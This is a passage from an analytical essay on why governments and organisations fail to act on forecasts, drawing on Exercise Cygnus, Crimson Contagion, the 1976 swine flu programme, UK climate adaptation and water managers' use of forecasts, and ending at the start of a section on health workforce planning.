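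Then preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, known as Operation Yellowhammer, took most of the remaining staff time. Hammond told the board in November 2018 that this work was growing. The chair reminded members that prioritising it should not mean neglecting everything else, but the board did not meet again for a year. In January 2019 Hammond's secretariat paused all but a few of its other activities. When the board met again in November 2019, officials recognised that they needed to "re-invigorate" it. Its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, after Covid-19 had begun to spread.

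In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had drafted the emergency bill and done some of the work on excess deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in health and social care, or revised the 2011 national influenza strategy. The bill may have been ready partly because officials could draft it without finding more beds or care workers.

The devolved governments had similar trouble. Scotland's board met every two months until November 2018, then not again until June 2019, and eight of the 22 recommendations were incomplete there when the pandemic began. Northern Ireland, which had no functioning government from 2017 to 2020, paused its planning for health and social care to work on Yellowhammer. In Wales, officials seem to have decided to wait for the UK board to update the 2011 strategy, but the board never updated it.

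### How a board can reassure a minister

Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, and officials told him about Cygnus and the readiness board. He told the inquiry that this had reassured him, because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". Yet Hammond had reported a lack of resources almost a year earlier, and the board had stopped meeting within four months of Hancock's appointment.

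Hancock gave this evidence after the pandemic, when he had an obvious interest in explaining why he had not asked more questions. Still, a new minister would have found many signs of progress. The prime minister had recognised the risk, the board had a work plan, and Hancock's predecessor had reported achievements to colleagues. To discover the problem, Hancock would have had to ask when the board had last met, how many people worked for it and which of the 22 lessons it had completed.

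The exercise did lead to action, since the government would not have set up the board without it. But the board may have made further action less likely by persuading ministers that someone was already dealing with the problem. Brunsson argues that a speech can have this effect, and here a committee may have had it unintentionally. An institution's announcement of an AI task force is therefore weak evidence that it is preparing, unless it also publishes the task force's budget and completed work.

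### Why the work stopped

Hallett identifies three causes of inaction and a possible fourth. Officials repeatedly moved limited resources to more urgent work. They wrote long documents and new procedures instead of building the capacity that the exercises had found lacking, and the system was so complicated that it was unclear who was responsible. Staff and ministers changed often, so people forgot earlier lessons. The possible fourth cause is that the government kept the results of exercises from people who might have pressed it to act.

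In the first cause, urgent work crowded out important work, and Yellowhammer is the clearest example. But Yellowhammer cannot explain the whole delay, because the programme was already short of staff in 2017 and had missed its first deadline before no-deal planning peaked. Hallett concludes that the board would not have finished on time even without Yellowhammer. The Cabinet Office also routinely moved staff between emergencies, and one official counted at least 32 events since 2009 that had forced it to do so.

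The former ministers Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove defended the decision. Dowden told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and Gove agreed. The inquiry also heard that officials had learned more about supply chains, built better relationships with industry and increased stocks of critical medicines. These benefits may well have been substantial, although Dowden and Gove were defending a policy they had helped to run. However, the benefits did not replace the missing plans for social care or large-scale testing.

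The 15,000 recruits also weaken the claim that the government had no one to spare. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and that finishing the plans would cut its cost by £10 billion. A one-year pause would then cost £200 million on average, while employing 50 officials for that year at £100,000 each would cost £5 million. Moving the existing team to Yellowhammer may have been sensible, because the government knew when it was due to leave the European Union but not when a pandemic would start. But on these figures, it should have brought in other staff to continue the pandemic planning.

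The same warnings had also recurred since 2003. That year, after Britain's first case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which is caused by a coronavirus, Exercise Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, hospital capacity and care homes. Britain had 368 suspected SARS cases but only one confirmed case. Later exercises found many of the same weaknesses. Hallett argues that exercises and reports had become ends in themselves, so officials could complete an exercise without fixing anything.

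Secrecy made it harder for others to fix the gaps. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the local emergency-planning partnerships, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report in 2020, after another body went to court for it. The association did not hear of Exercise Alice, a 2016 coronavirus exercise, until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

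### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, only months before Covid-19, the United States Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a similar exercise, the four-day Crimson Contagion, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of influenza from China to other countries, and the exercise began 47 days after the first American case. Forecasts projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

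According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), federal policy put HHS in charge but gave it no means to assign tasks to other departments or pay for their help. Influenza did not count as a major disaster under the main disaster relief law, so the federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable. HHS would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as a severe pandemic strain appeared. The country could not make enough vaccines, masks, syringes or protective equipment, and worldwide shortages would prevent it from importing them. Participants were unsure how far they could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to get companies to produce what was missing.

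HuffPost, citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little in response to many of these lessons. But Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of inaction than Cygnus, because the administration had only about five months between the end of the exercise on 16 August 2019 and the arrival of the virus, while the British government had more than three years. The final report on Crimson Contagion is dated January 2020. No administration could have built a domestic mask industry in five months, though the Trump administration might have clarified who was in charge.

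The more serious criticism concerns the years before the exercise. HHS describes its main findings as gaps that the exercise confirmed, and says it planned the series because of lessons from the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika. Several remedies also required new money or legal powers that HHS could not give itself. As in Britain, few people could read the findings. HHS told recipients to share the report only with those who needed to know and to keep unattended copies in a locked container. It released the report in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

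### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan did prepare after outbreaks of related diseases. In 2015 South Korea had a serious outbreak of MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), which is also caused by a coronavirus, and quarantined about 17,000 people. Hallett reports that it then developed spare hospital and isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could rapidly increase testing. When Covid-19 reached the country in January 2020, health workers could find and isolate infectious people quickly. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, could also expand testing fast. Within a few days it identified people who might have been exposed and required them to quarantine, and it restricted international travel early.

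British officials knew about much of this experience. The Health Protection Agency wrote in 2005 that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had controlled SARS elsewhere, even without a rapid test or a vaccine. At Exercise Alice in February 2016, participants considered a MERS outbreak in England that grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They discussed the South Korean response and agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan to scale up testing and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health did not assign anyone to the actions. It partly completed some of them, but never produced the briefing paper or the plan for quarantine. By September 2016 it had also suspended a study of quarantine in East Asia to save staff time.

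This comparison suggests that suffering an outbreak prompts more preparation than reading about one. Britain's own record fits this pattern. After Ebola reached the country in 2014, with only three cases, the government set up a programme for dangerous infections and commissioned four new treatment centres for airborne diseases, with two beds each. Hallett calls the programme a notable success for small outbreaks, the kind Britain had just experienced, but it was far too small for a pandemic.

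Two successful countries do not establish the point, particularly when investigators chose them because they succeeded. Canada also had a deadly SARS outbreak in 2003, but unlike Taiwan it did not contain Covid-19 in 2020. South Korea and Taiwan also differed from Britain in their laws, borders and willingness to isolate people. Witnesses told the inquiry that officials in East Asia believed they could stop a virus from spreading, while British officials mostly planned to cope with its effects. The East Asian officials may have formed that belief because of SARS and MERS, or they may have already held it.

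If experience matters this much, it is harder to win support for measures against threats without a close precedent. Officials preparing for AI systems that can replace most office workers have forecasts and exercises, as the readiness board had, but no similar earlier episode they can cite to persuade a finance ministry.

### Would finishing the plan have been enough?

Hallett's report states that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Cygnus covered only influenza, and because its scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, participants could not practise stopping the virus early. The 2011 strategy was also for influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. No British exercise had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Even if a readiness board had completed all 22 lessons on time, the country would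 still have lacked most of these measures.

Some of the unfinished work, such as staffing care homes and finding space in hospitals, would have helped in any pandemic. The board's work plan also left out three tasks that ministers had agreed in February 2017. These might have been more useful still, since they included staying at home, planning for different types of pandemic and stronger measures against transmission. The actions from Exercise Alice show that officials had considered a coronavirus, but the exercise dealt with only dozens of cases. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for health protection, regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale" for such diseases and never planned for mass testing.

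The poor match between plan and pandemic reduces the expected benefit of preparing but does not remove it. In the earlier example, a measure costs 3 and avoids a loss of 20, so it is worth taking if the probability of a pandemic is above 15%. Suppose half of all pandemics are influenza, and the measure avoids a loss of only 6 against any other disease. The average loss avoided falls to 13, and the threshold rises to about 23%. A cheaper measure that works against many diseases, such as agreements with private laboratories to expand testing, may then be a better choice than a detailed influenza plan.

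Hallett concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had implemented the lessons of all its past exercises under the system she recommends. Her conclusion is plausible but untestable, and it may reflect hindsight bias because the inquiry worked backwards from a disaster. In 2017 officials also had to plan for terrorism, floods and a departure from the European Union.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

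The United States once acted quickly on a pandemic forecast that proved wrong. Early in 1976 a new strain of influenza infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus that scientists then thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. They thought another pandemic was possible, but most of their doubts had dropped out of the warning by the time it reached the White House. David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year.

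In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Vaccinations began in October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. The government suspended the programme that month after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

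Ford's decision could have been right even though the forecast was false. Suppose that in March there was a 5% chance of a pandemic, and that vaccinating everyone would prevent 100,000 deaths if one came. The programme would save 5,000 lives on average, at $27,000 each. At the risk measured later, vaccinating 200 million people would also cause about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, though nobody knew this in March. Most patients recover, so the programme would still have been worth starting.

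By October the calculation had changed because months had passed without an outbreak anywhere. If the chance had fallen to 0.1%, vaccination would prevent 100 deaths on average and still cause 2,000 cases of the syndrome. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote a history of the episode for the next health secretary in 1978, argued that officials had decided too much too soon. They could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to inject it. Instead they made both decisions together and did not settle what evidence would lead them to reconsider. Supporters of immediate vaccination had objected at the time that influenza could spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

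Ordering vaccine in March 1976 but waiting to use it would have kept the option of protecting people if the virus returned, and would have avoided most of the harm. Officials could have agreed in advance on what would trigger its use. Most of the work left unfinished after Cygnus was preparation, like ordering the vaccine. A plan to bring in extra care workers injures nobody if the pandemic never comes, so the failure of 1976 is a poor reason for having left it undone.

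False alarms can also make institutions less willing to act later. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was mild, and Britain did not need much of the vaccine and protective equipment it had stockpiled. In an official review in 2010, Deirdre Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective", although Meyer treats the international response as an over-reaction. Hine also warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. According to Hallett, the mild outbreak gave British governments a false sense of security. They had seen their system work under light pressure and paid too little attention to how it might fail under heavier pressure.

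### What the government did with the inquiry's recommendations

Hallett's ten recommendations, made in July 2024, were themselves a warning that included specific measures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes them with each government's responses. The table compares them with the UK government's position, mostly as given a year later in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025).

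| Recommendation | UK government's response |
|---|---|
| One ministerial committee for major emergencies, with the leader or deputy leader in the chair | Set up in July 2024 under another senior minister; marked closed |
| End the system in which one department leads on each risk | Declined; the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on the largest risks |
| Assess a range of scenarios, not one worst case | Review of the method to begin in late 2025 |
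| A single UK-wide emergency strategy | Declined; Resilience Action Plan published in July 2025 |
| Better data, and research projects ready to start in a pandemic | Several new data tools, with more planned |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Exercise Pegasus held in autumn 2025 |
| Exercise reports within three months and action plans within six | Reports promised, but they may take up to 12 months |
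| Reports to Parliament at least every three years, including costs and benefits | Annual statement to Parliament; marked closed |
| Outside "red teams" to challenge official plans | Pilot in autumn 2025, with a wider service due in autumn 2026 |
| An independent statutory body | Declined; panels of outside experts to start work in April 2026 |

The government did not carry out every closed recommendation in full. The ministerial committee meets most of the first recommendation, but the prime minister created it in the same month Hallett reported, so her report may not have been the cause. The annual statement to Parliament already existed when Hallett wrote, and she had criticised it for lacking deadlines and an analysis of what it would cost to accept risks rather than reduce them.

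The Cabinet Office has a reasonable argument for refusing to end the lead department system. It says that the department responsible for a sector has the expertise and contacts to plan for it, and that duplicating its work at the centre would cause confusion. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to take over because departments had not resolved problems that involved several of them, such as health checks at borders. Under the compromise, the Cabinet Office and the responsible department share the lead. Sharing the lead has not always been enough, since the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health also chaired the readiness board jointly. The Cabinet Office says that its new risk boards meet more often and can refer problems to the ministerial committee. In December 2025 a health minister confirmed, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), that the health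 department still led on pandemics.

Exercise Pegasus corrected one clear weakness of Cygnus by making participants consider how to stop a disease other than influenza before it was widespread. Over three days in September and October 2025, they dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus, according to parliamentary proceedings republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the government would publish its findings in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On that timetable, councils and care homes would wait about a year after the first three phases for the full report.

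The UK government had used some early findings by then. Its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026 after missing a target of autumn 2025, draws on Pegasus and the inquiry and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. Officials had been due to revise that strategy after Cygnus, nine years earlier. The government announced about £1 billion for health protection at the same time. Its announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, promised new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of chemicals and equipment for testing.

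This is much closer to action than anything that followed Cygnus, because it funds a capacity that Britain lacked in 2020. It meets part of the test of influence because the strategy names both the inquiry and the exercise. A full test would also require knowing how much of the £1 billion the government would have spent on health protection anyway. Britain had also just suffered a pandemic, so the spending fits the experience of South Korea and Taiwan better than the idea that governments act on forecasts. The strategy runs to 2030, and the UK government describes it as rebuilding readiness, not as a plan for responding to a pandemic.

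In September 2026 the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK rated the government's progress on 36 recommendations from the inquiry's first three reports, which cover political decisions and the health service as well as preparedness. Its *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* lists 11 as on track, 13 as having made moderate progress and six as having made little. The government had rejected the other six. The group is campaigning for full implementation, so its ratings may be stricter than a neutral auditor's, but it publishes a rating for each recommendation that others can dispute.

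Earlier inquiries give the families reason to keep watching. Around 30 inquiries into British health care scandals over three decades made more than 1,400 recommendations, but researchers found evidence of implementation for only about 300, according to Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*. Some of the others may have led to changes that nobody recorded. The Cabinet Office now runs its own public dashboard. On 19 November 2026 the Covid inquiry published its report on testing, tracing and isolation, issues that Exercise Shipshape had begun to raise in 2003. Eight days later the Cabinet Office announced a redesign of the dashboard.

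## Climate forecasts and adaptation

*Feeling at risk matters* (O'Connor, Dow and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of managers of local water systems in the United States. Managers who considered weather and climate forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than managers who considered them unreliable. This suggests that doubt is not the main reason institutions ignore forecasts.

### Trust without use

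*Why Don't Community Water System Managers Use Weather and Climate Forecasts?*, by Yarnal, O'Connor and colleagues, describes focus groups followed by a postal survey of 784 water systems in the Pennsylvania part of the Susquehanna River basin and 527 in South Carolina. The researchers received 405 and 269 valid replies, about half of the systems contacted in each place. They also held several rounds of follow-up interviews, including 60 with managers in four states.

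The best predictor of forecast use was whether managers felt at risk. Those who expected the weather to cause problems in the next decade were much more likely to use forecasts, and they had often had such problems in the previous five years. Managers of larger water systems, and of systems that drew on rivers and lakes instead of wells, also used forecasts more for some purposes.

Five years of experience is a poor guide to the risk of a rare event. If a serious drought has a 5% chance of occurring in any year, a system has a 77% chance of going five years without one. Most managers of equally vulnerable systems would therefore have no recent drought to remember, and the survey suggests they would pay less attention to forecasts as a result.

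Some of the pattern may be sensible, though, because a system that flooded recently may be in a more flood-prone place than its neighbours, so its manager has more to gain from a forecast. A single survey also cannot show whether awareness of risk leads managers to use forecasts or reading forecasts makes them more aware of risk. Half of the managers did not reply, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

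Even so, the survey separates accepting a forecast from acting on it more clearly than most of the evidence on warnings does. It suggests that proving a forecast's accuracy to water managers will do little to increase its use. Yarnal and colleagues recommend reminding managers of past trouble in their own systems and translating forecasts into terms they already work with. A national map of below-average rainfall may not interest a manager, but a state drought index that points to an official drought watch probably will. Members of the team forecast the probability that drought in South Carolina would reach the levels that trigger water restrictions. They expected managers to find these forecasts more useful, but they give no figures on whether managers used them.

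### Why a cautious manager prefers the old method

Rayner, Lach and Ingram (2005), in *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps*, looked for the reasons inside the organisations. In the late 1990s they conducted more than 120 interviews in Southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington, DC, area. They recruited interviewees through contacts and recommendations rather than at random, so the interviews show how managers reasoned but not how common each reason was.

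The forecasts covered a season or a year ahead and relied on the El Niño cycle in the Pacific Ocean. They predicted whether temperature and rainfall across several states would be above, near or below average, and were right slightly more than half the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the three outcomes were equally likely.

The reason managers gave most often for not using these forecasts was that the forecasts were unreliable, yet only one manager had direct knowledge of how accurate they had been. Several asked for at least 90% confidence but could not explain why they needed that level, or in some cases what it meant. One emergency manager paid a consultant for forecasts based on the government's free ones. The manager doubted that the consultant's forecasts were any more accurate, but they arrived every Friday at 4 p.m., in time to plan weekend staffing.

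Managers also tended to think the forecasts would be useful to someone else. Water suppliers recommended them to hydroelectric companies, which recommended them to emergency managers, who recommended them to farmers using irrigation. The farmers already used seasonal forecasts and wanted at least five years of evidence that the new ones were better.

Rayner and colleagues traced this caution to how water managers judge their own success. The public expects water to be always available, safe and cheap, and notices the people who supply it only when something goes wrong. One manager knew the job was going well when customers "aren't storming the building". The interviews implied a simple set of rewards and penalties:

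| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Established methods** | Little attention ("business as usual") | Some attention ("soon forgotten") |
| **New methods** | Little attention ("why bother?") | A great deal of attention ("heads will roll") |

Suppose a manager loses 1 unit of reputation when established methods fail and 10 when new ones fail. If established methods fail 10% of the time, the manager's expected loss is 0.1. A forecast that halves the failure rate would help customers but raise the manager's expected loss to 0.5. The manager benefits only if the forecast cuts the failure rate below 1%. Demanding near-perfect reliability therefore makes sense for the manager's career, even if the needs of the water supply do not justify it.

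When the public is already worried, managers can get into trouble for ignoring a warning. During the strong El Niño of 1997, emergency managers who said they needed proven accuracy still responded to public concern by putting sandbags around buildings and plugging holes in manhole covers. One city used the publicity to buy an automatic sandbagging machine, which it had not used again by the time of the interviews. Rayner and colleagues conclude that managers will act on a probability as low as 50% if the event is severe enough for them to fear being blamed.

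Some people preferred the forecasts to stay vague. A construction manager in California had to install disruptive erosion protection whenever a storm was forecast, but was not responsible for damage from a storm that nobody had predicted. A more accurate forecast would have given the manager more work and made it harder to avoid responsibility for damage.

### Forecasts at the wrong scale

Managers also had sound reasons not to use seasonal forecasts. A forecast for several states was of little use to an official in Southern California who said that "it can rain in one canyon, but not in the next watershed". The forecasts also covered the wrong period, because few decisions depended on what would happen next season. Operators who turned on pumps or released water from reservoirs needed forecasts for the next few hours or days, while engineers who planned new infrastructure needed trends over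 20 years or more.

Where such decisions existed, laws, contracts and fixed equipment often settled them in advance, so even an accurate forecast had no value. Some suppliers thought they would gain more from replacing leaky pipes than from using forecasts. Rayner and colleagues also doubt that relying on the forecasts would have made society better off. A utility that used them to keep smaller reserves would save money in most years, but one bad drought could wipe out the savings.

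Forecasts did change decisions when someone with a stake in the result pushed for them. In the Pacific Northwest, fish scientists representing Native American tribes wanted seasonal forecasts included in models of the Columbia River. The Army Corps of Engineers, which operates many federal dams, reran its model with the forecasts and revised its position on water levels for the spawning season. The scientists had little power over the river, so they had less to lose from a new method than the agencies that managed the river.

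The Corps also sets standards that other agencies copy, and following those standards protects managers from blame. Its staff said that adopting an innovation took 10 to 15 years. Rayner and colleagues estimated that building the seasonal forecasts into the industry's models would take at least 15 years.

*Are forecasts still for wimps?* (2017) revisits the same organisations in the Pacific Northwest more than 15 years after the first interviews. By then, live monitoring and forecasts for three to five days ahead had become an important part of decisions, although most users did not understand how they were made. Technically trained staff used long-range climate models, adjusted to smaller regions, to plan infrastructure. Seasonal forecasts still served mostly as background for planning.

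Managers used the forecasts that matched the timing of a decision they already had to make. Better technology helped, but the passage of time alone did not lead them to use the seasonal forecasts. Similarly, some American cities adopted new wording for letters they already sent but dropped most of the letters they had not sent before. The return visit covered only one region, and many managers already relied on short-term forecasts in the 1990s, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

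### A country with a legal duty to prepare

British law prevents the national government from simply ignoring climate forecasts. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires it to assess the risks of climate change every five years and publish a programme for adaptation (preparing buildings, services and land for a changed climate). The Climate Change Committee, an independent adviser created by the Act, judges progress every two years. The government must respond to Parliament, but it can reject the committee's recommendations and pursue its aims in other ways (Climate Change Committee, 2026).

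The current programme, the third, runs from 2023 to 2028. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025) scored it on 46 outcomes, such as whether railways can withstand extreme weather and whether buildings overheat. For each outcome the committee gave one score for policies and plans and another for delivery, meaning what has physically or practically changed. Its scores add up as follows:

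| Score | Policies and plans | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 0 |
| Partial | 15 | 6 |
| Limited | 18 | 19 |
| Insufficient | 9 | 12 |
| Not enough evidence to score | 1 | 9 |

Thirty-seven outcomes were scored on both plans and delivery. Plans scored higher than delivery for 20, the same for 13 and lower for four. Plans normally come before results, so this gap is more surprising in the government's third programme than it would be in a new policy. The committee also found that the great majority of delivery scores had not changed since 2023.

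The committee listed three outcomes on which delivery had improved since 2023, in water, energy and transport, all concerning how a failure in one system, such as the power supply, affects another. The new evidence for these improvements came mainly from reports in which infrastructure companies described how they were beginning to understand these connections. The one decline in delivery it listed was in water, where companies were repairing leaks too slowly to meet their own target. Over the same period, 11 scores for plans improved and four got worse.

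The law has therefore been much more effective at producing documents than at changing the conditions they describe. It also does not guarantee good documents, since 27 of the 46 plans scored "limited" or "insufficient". Activists challenged the third programme in court on human rights grounds and lost, according to Carbon Brief, a news site that covers climate policy.

These scores are the committee's own judgements. Where the government has set no target, the committee has to decide what adequate preparation would look like, so a low score may partly reflect a difference in ambition between the two. The committee could not find enough data to judge delivery for nine outcomes. The government may have made progress on these, but it will find that hard to show if it does not measure it.

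Governments have also taken practical steps since 2008. *Climate adaptation* (2026), by the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, lists large investments in flood protection, changes to building regulations and commitments to new reservoirs. Nobody knows how many of these would have happened without the Act. Britain built flood defences long before it had a climate law, and a bad flood is often enough to get more of them funded.

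### Where the plans were better

The three outcomes with good plans were the rail network, the main national roads, and the disclosure of climate risks by financial institutions. Plans for local roads were insufficient. Local roads face much the same weather as national ones, but many separate councils own them, while one public company runs the main roads in England. The committee found higher scores mostly in regulated infrastructure and publicly funded work such as flood defence, where an organisation has both responsibility and funding.

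This supports the idea that institutions fail to act when nobody is responsible for the response. Adrian Ramsay, a Green Party member of Parliament, makes the same complaint about the government as a whole. In *The government must take more responsibility for climate adaptation*, Ramsay (2026) warns that adaptation risks becoming "everyone's responsibility and nobody's job". The environment department, Defra, coordinates the national programme, but others are responsible for most of the hospitals, schools, roads and houses that need to change.

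Efforts to adapt can also be compared with efforts to reduce emissions, which the same committee monitors under the same Act. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) quotes Baroness Brown, who chairs the committee's work on adaptation, as saying in May 2026 that Britain had made "very strong progress" on emissions since 2008 but had done "nothing like enough" about the effects of climate change. The Act sets binding numerical limits on emissions, but for adaptation it requires an assessment and a programme without stating what level of protection the programme must achieve.

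Binding targets are a plausible reason for the difference, but not the only one. The Institute for Government (2026), a think tank, calls adaptation the "poor relation" of emissions policy, which has its own department, large budgets, many campaigners and a simple goal in net zero. Cheaper wind and solar power would also have reduced emissions somewhat without the law. Hodgkin and Rutter, in *The Climate Change Committee analysis is clear*, write that the original bill gave the committee no role in adaptation and Parliament added one against the government's wishes. The weaker duty may therefore be both a result and a cause of the government's lack of interest.

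### What the government did next

In October 2025 the government replied to the committee's findings. The UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025) welcomed them and agreed that the need for resilience was "more urgent than ever". It answered the four main recommendations largely with further documents and procedures:

| The committee asked for | The government's reply |
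|---|---|
| Clear, measurable objectives during 2025 | Objectives in the next programme, due in 2028 |
| Better coordination between departments | A general resilience plan, new risk analyses and a review of the existing steering board |
| Enough money, and a way to track spending on adaptation | Updated guidance on appraising projects, and a climate check on bids for capital spending |
| Regular national data on progress | A framework for monitoring and evaluation |

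The reply did not take up the request to label adaptation spending in budgets, which would have made it easier to see whether the money matched the plans. It did include more than £10.5 billion for flood and coastal defences by 2035/36, or about £1 billion a year if spread over ten years. The committee has since said that the UK needs to spend £1.6 billion to £2.2 billion a year to stop flood risk from increasing, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

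The Climate Change Committee wrote in a letter that governments had "repeatedly failed on their ambitions" and that the next adaptation programme would have to be "materially different" to be of value, according to Envirotec's *CCC calls on government to urgently raise ambition levels* (2025). Baroness Brown had made a similar complaint in 2021, when she described adaptation as "under-resourced, underfunded and often ignored", according to Carbon Brief.

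In May 2026 the Climate Change Committee changed its approach and published a list of solutions as well as risks. Its *British way of life under threat from heat, flooding and drought* summarises the proposals, which include cooling in hospitals and schools, a maximum temperature for workplaces, more flood protection and faster repair of leaks. They would require about £11 billion of investment a year, and the committee's *A Well-Adapted UK 2026* (2026) gives a range of £7 billion to £22 billion. An accompanying technical assessment covered 41 risks and found that current action was not enough for any of them. Eight, including heat, flooding and food security, were in the most urgent category.

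Like the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, these proposals are specific enough to act on.

The government's first substantial response came on 13 July, when Defra's *Building a more resilient UK* (2026) announced that every department would plan for at least 2°C of global warming by 2050, as the committee had advised nine months earlier. The government also promised up to £30 million for evidence, of which £13 million was for better climate projections from the Met Office and £17 million for a centre to study which measures work. Regional authorities would get £3 million to assess risks and draw up plans. The government would not set measurable objectives until 2028, twenty years after the Act.

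A common planning assumption is a real change, because a department planning for 2°C of warming should design a hospital differently. But the new funding was small. About 36% of the Climate Change Committee's £11 billion, or roughly £4 billion a year, is for areas that the public sector usually pays for. The £33 million announced in July is less than 1% of that amount, and was nearly all for research and planning. The committee's *Response to the government's new climate adaptation package* welcomed the announcement but called for "significantly more funding". It cited a Met Office estimate that more than 2,700 people in England and Wales had died from heat during May and June.

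Local government can respond in the same way. In August, officials at Highland Council in Scotland asked councillors to note the committee's findings and recommend using them in a future action plan. Highland Council's *Fourth Climate Change Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the paper had "no immediate financial implications". The council already had strategies for flooding and coastal change, but the new assessment did not by itself lead to any spending.

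The summer of 2026 was the hottest in the UK since records began in 1884. If governments respond to recent experience as water managers seem to, spending should now rise. The early signs are mixed. In September the Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party committee of members of Parliament, announced an investigation into whether the government was doing and spending enough (*New inquiry*, 2026). In December New Economy Brief, a newsletter that favours more investment, complained that the main policy response to the heat had been a ban on disposable barbecues (*Taking climate adaptation seriously*, 2026). The government's risk assessment is due in January 2027, and a larger response may follow.

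### Cost and uncertainty as reasons to wait

The government's best defence is that it is short of money. The Institute for Government's *Adapting to climate change* (2024) acknowledges that adaptation needs substantial investment, which is harder to find when public finances are tight, but it also expects that failing to adapt would cost far more. Voters also tend to reward ministers more for relief than for prevention.

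The committee estimates that climate change could cost the UK between £60 billion and £260 billion a year by 2050 without further adaptation. Comparing that with the £11 billion a year for the whole adaptation programme overstates the case for it, because adaptation would prevent only part of the damage. The committee estimates that one package of measures against heat and water shortages would save up to £12 billion a year by the 2050s. Comparing that saving with the full £11 billion would also be misleading, because the package is only part of the programme.

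Individual measures are easier to judge. Flood resilience measures typically bring benefits about five times their cost, so they would still be worthwhile if the committee had overestimated the benefits fourfold. A finance ministry might still turn them down if it had better uses for the money. Shortage of money is a much weaker reason for constructing buildings that will need expensive changes later. Suppose shading costs 1 unit if included during construction and 4 units if added twenty years later. At 3% interest, the later cost is worth about 2.2 units today, so the builder should include shading if the chance of needing it is above 45%. According to the committee, 92% of existing homes are likely to overheat by 2050 if warming reaches 2°C.

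Uncertainty about local effects is a better reason for delay in some cases than in others. The 2026 assessment found that almost a third of the risks it covers need urgent research into their long-term effects, but that most sectors already have enough evidence for more action in the near term. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall may benefit from the Met Office's new projections, since a wall that is too low could be useless and one that is too high wastes money. But some hospitals have operating theatres that already become unusable in heatwaves, which is reason enough to install cooling without a better forecast for 2050.

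## Workforce planning in health care and for AI

Health services have to act on forecasts because doctors take a decade or more to qualify fully. English governments resisted a duty to publish staffing forecasts, and when a plan eventually followed, they funded only its first years. The United States limited its funding for training doctors because it was forecast to have too many, but six years later its own advisers were predicting a shortage.

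### Why the cost comes long before the benefit

The National Audit Office's *NHS England’s modelling for the Long Term Workforce Plan* (2024), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, lists how long clinical training takes in England. The last column shows when someone who began in autumn 2024 would finish.

| Profession | Length of training | Fully qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or midwife | 3 years | 2027 |
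| General practitioner (GP) | About 10 years | 2034 |
| Hospital consultant | 12 to 15 years | 2036 to 2039 |

In 2017, putting one student through medical school cost about £230,000, of which the government paid £163,000. British general elections are at most five years apart, and a medical degree usually takes five years. A government that pays for extra students will therefore usually face an election before any of them starts work as a doctor.

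Ministers can also hire people who trained abroad, which is quicker than training more at home. In 2021-22 and 2022-23, nurses who had trained outside the UK made up 48% of new entries on the professional register. Recruitment from abroad reduces the loss a government expects if it trains too few people at home, so a shortage has to be more likely before training more becomes worthwhile. Part of the loss then falls on the countries that trained those nurses.

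### England's long wait for a forecast

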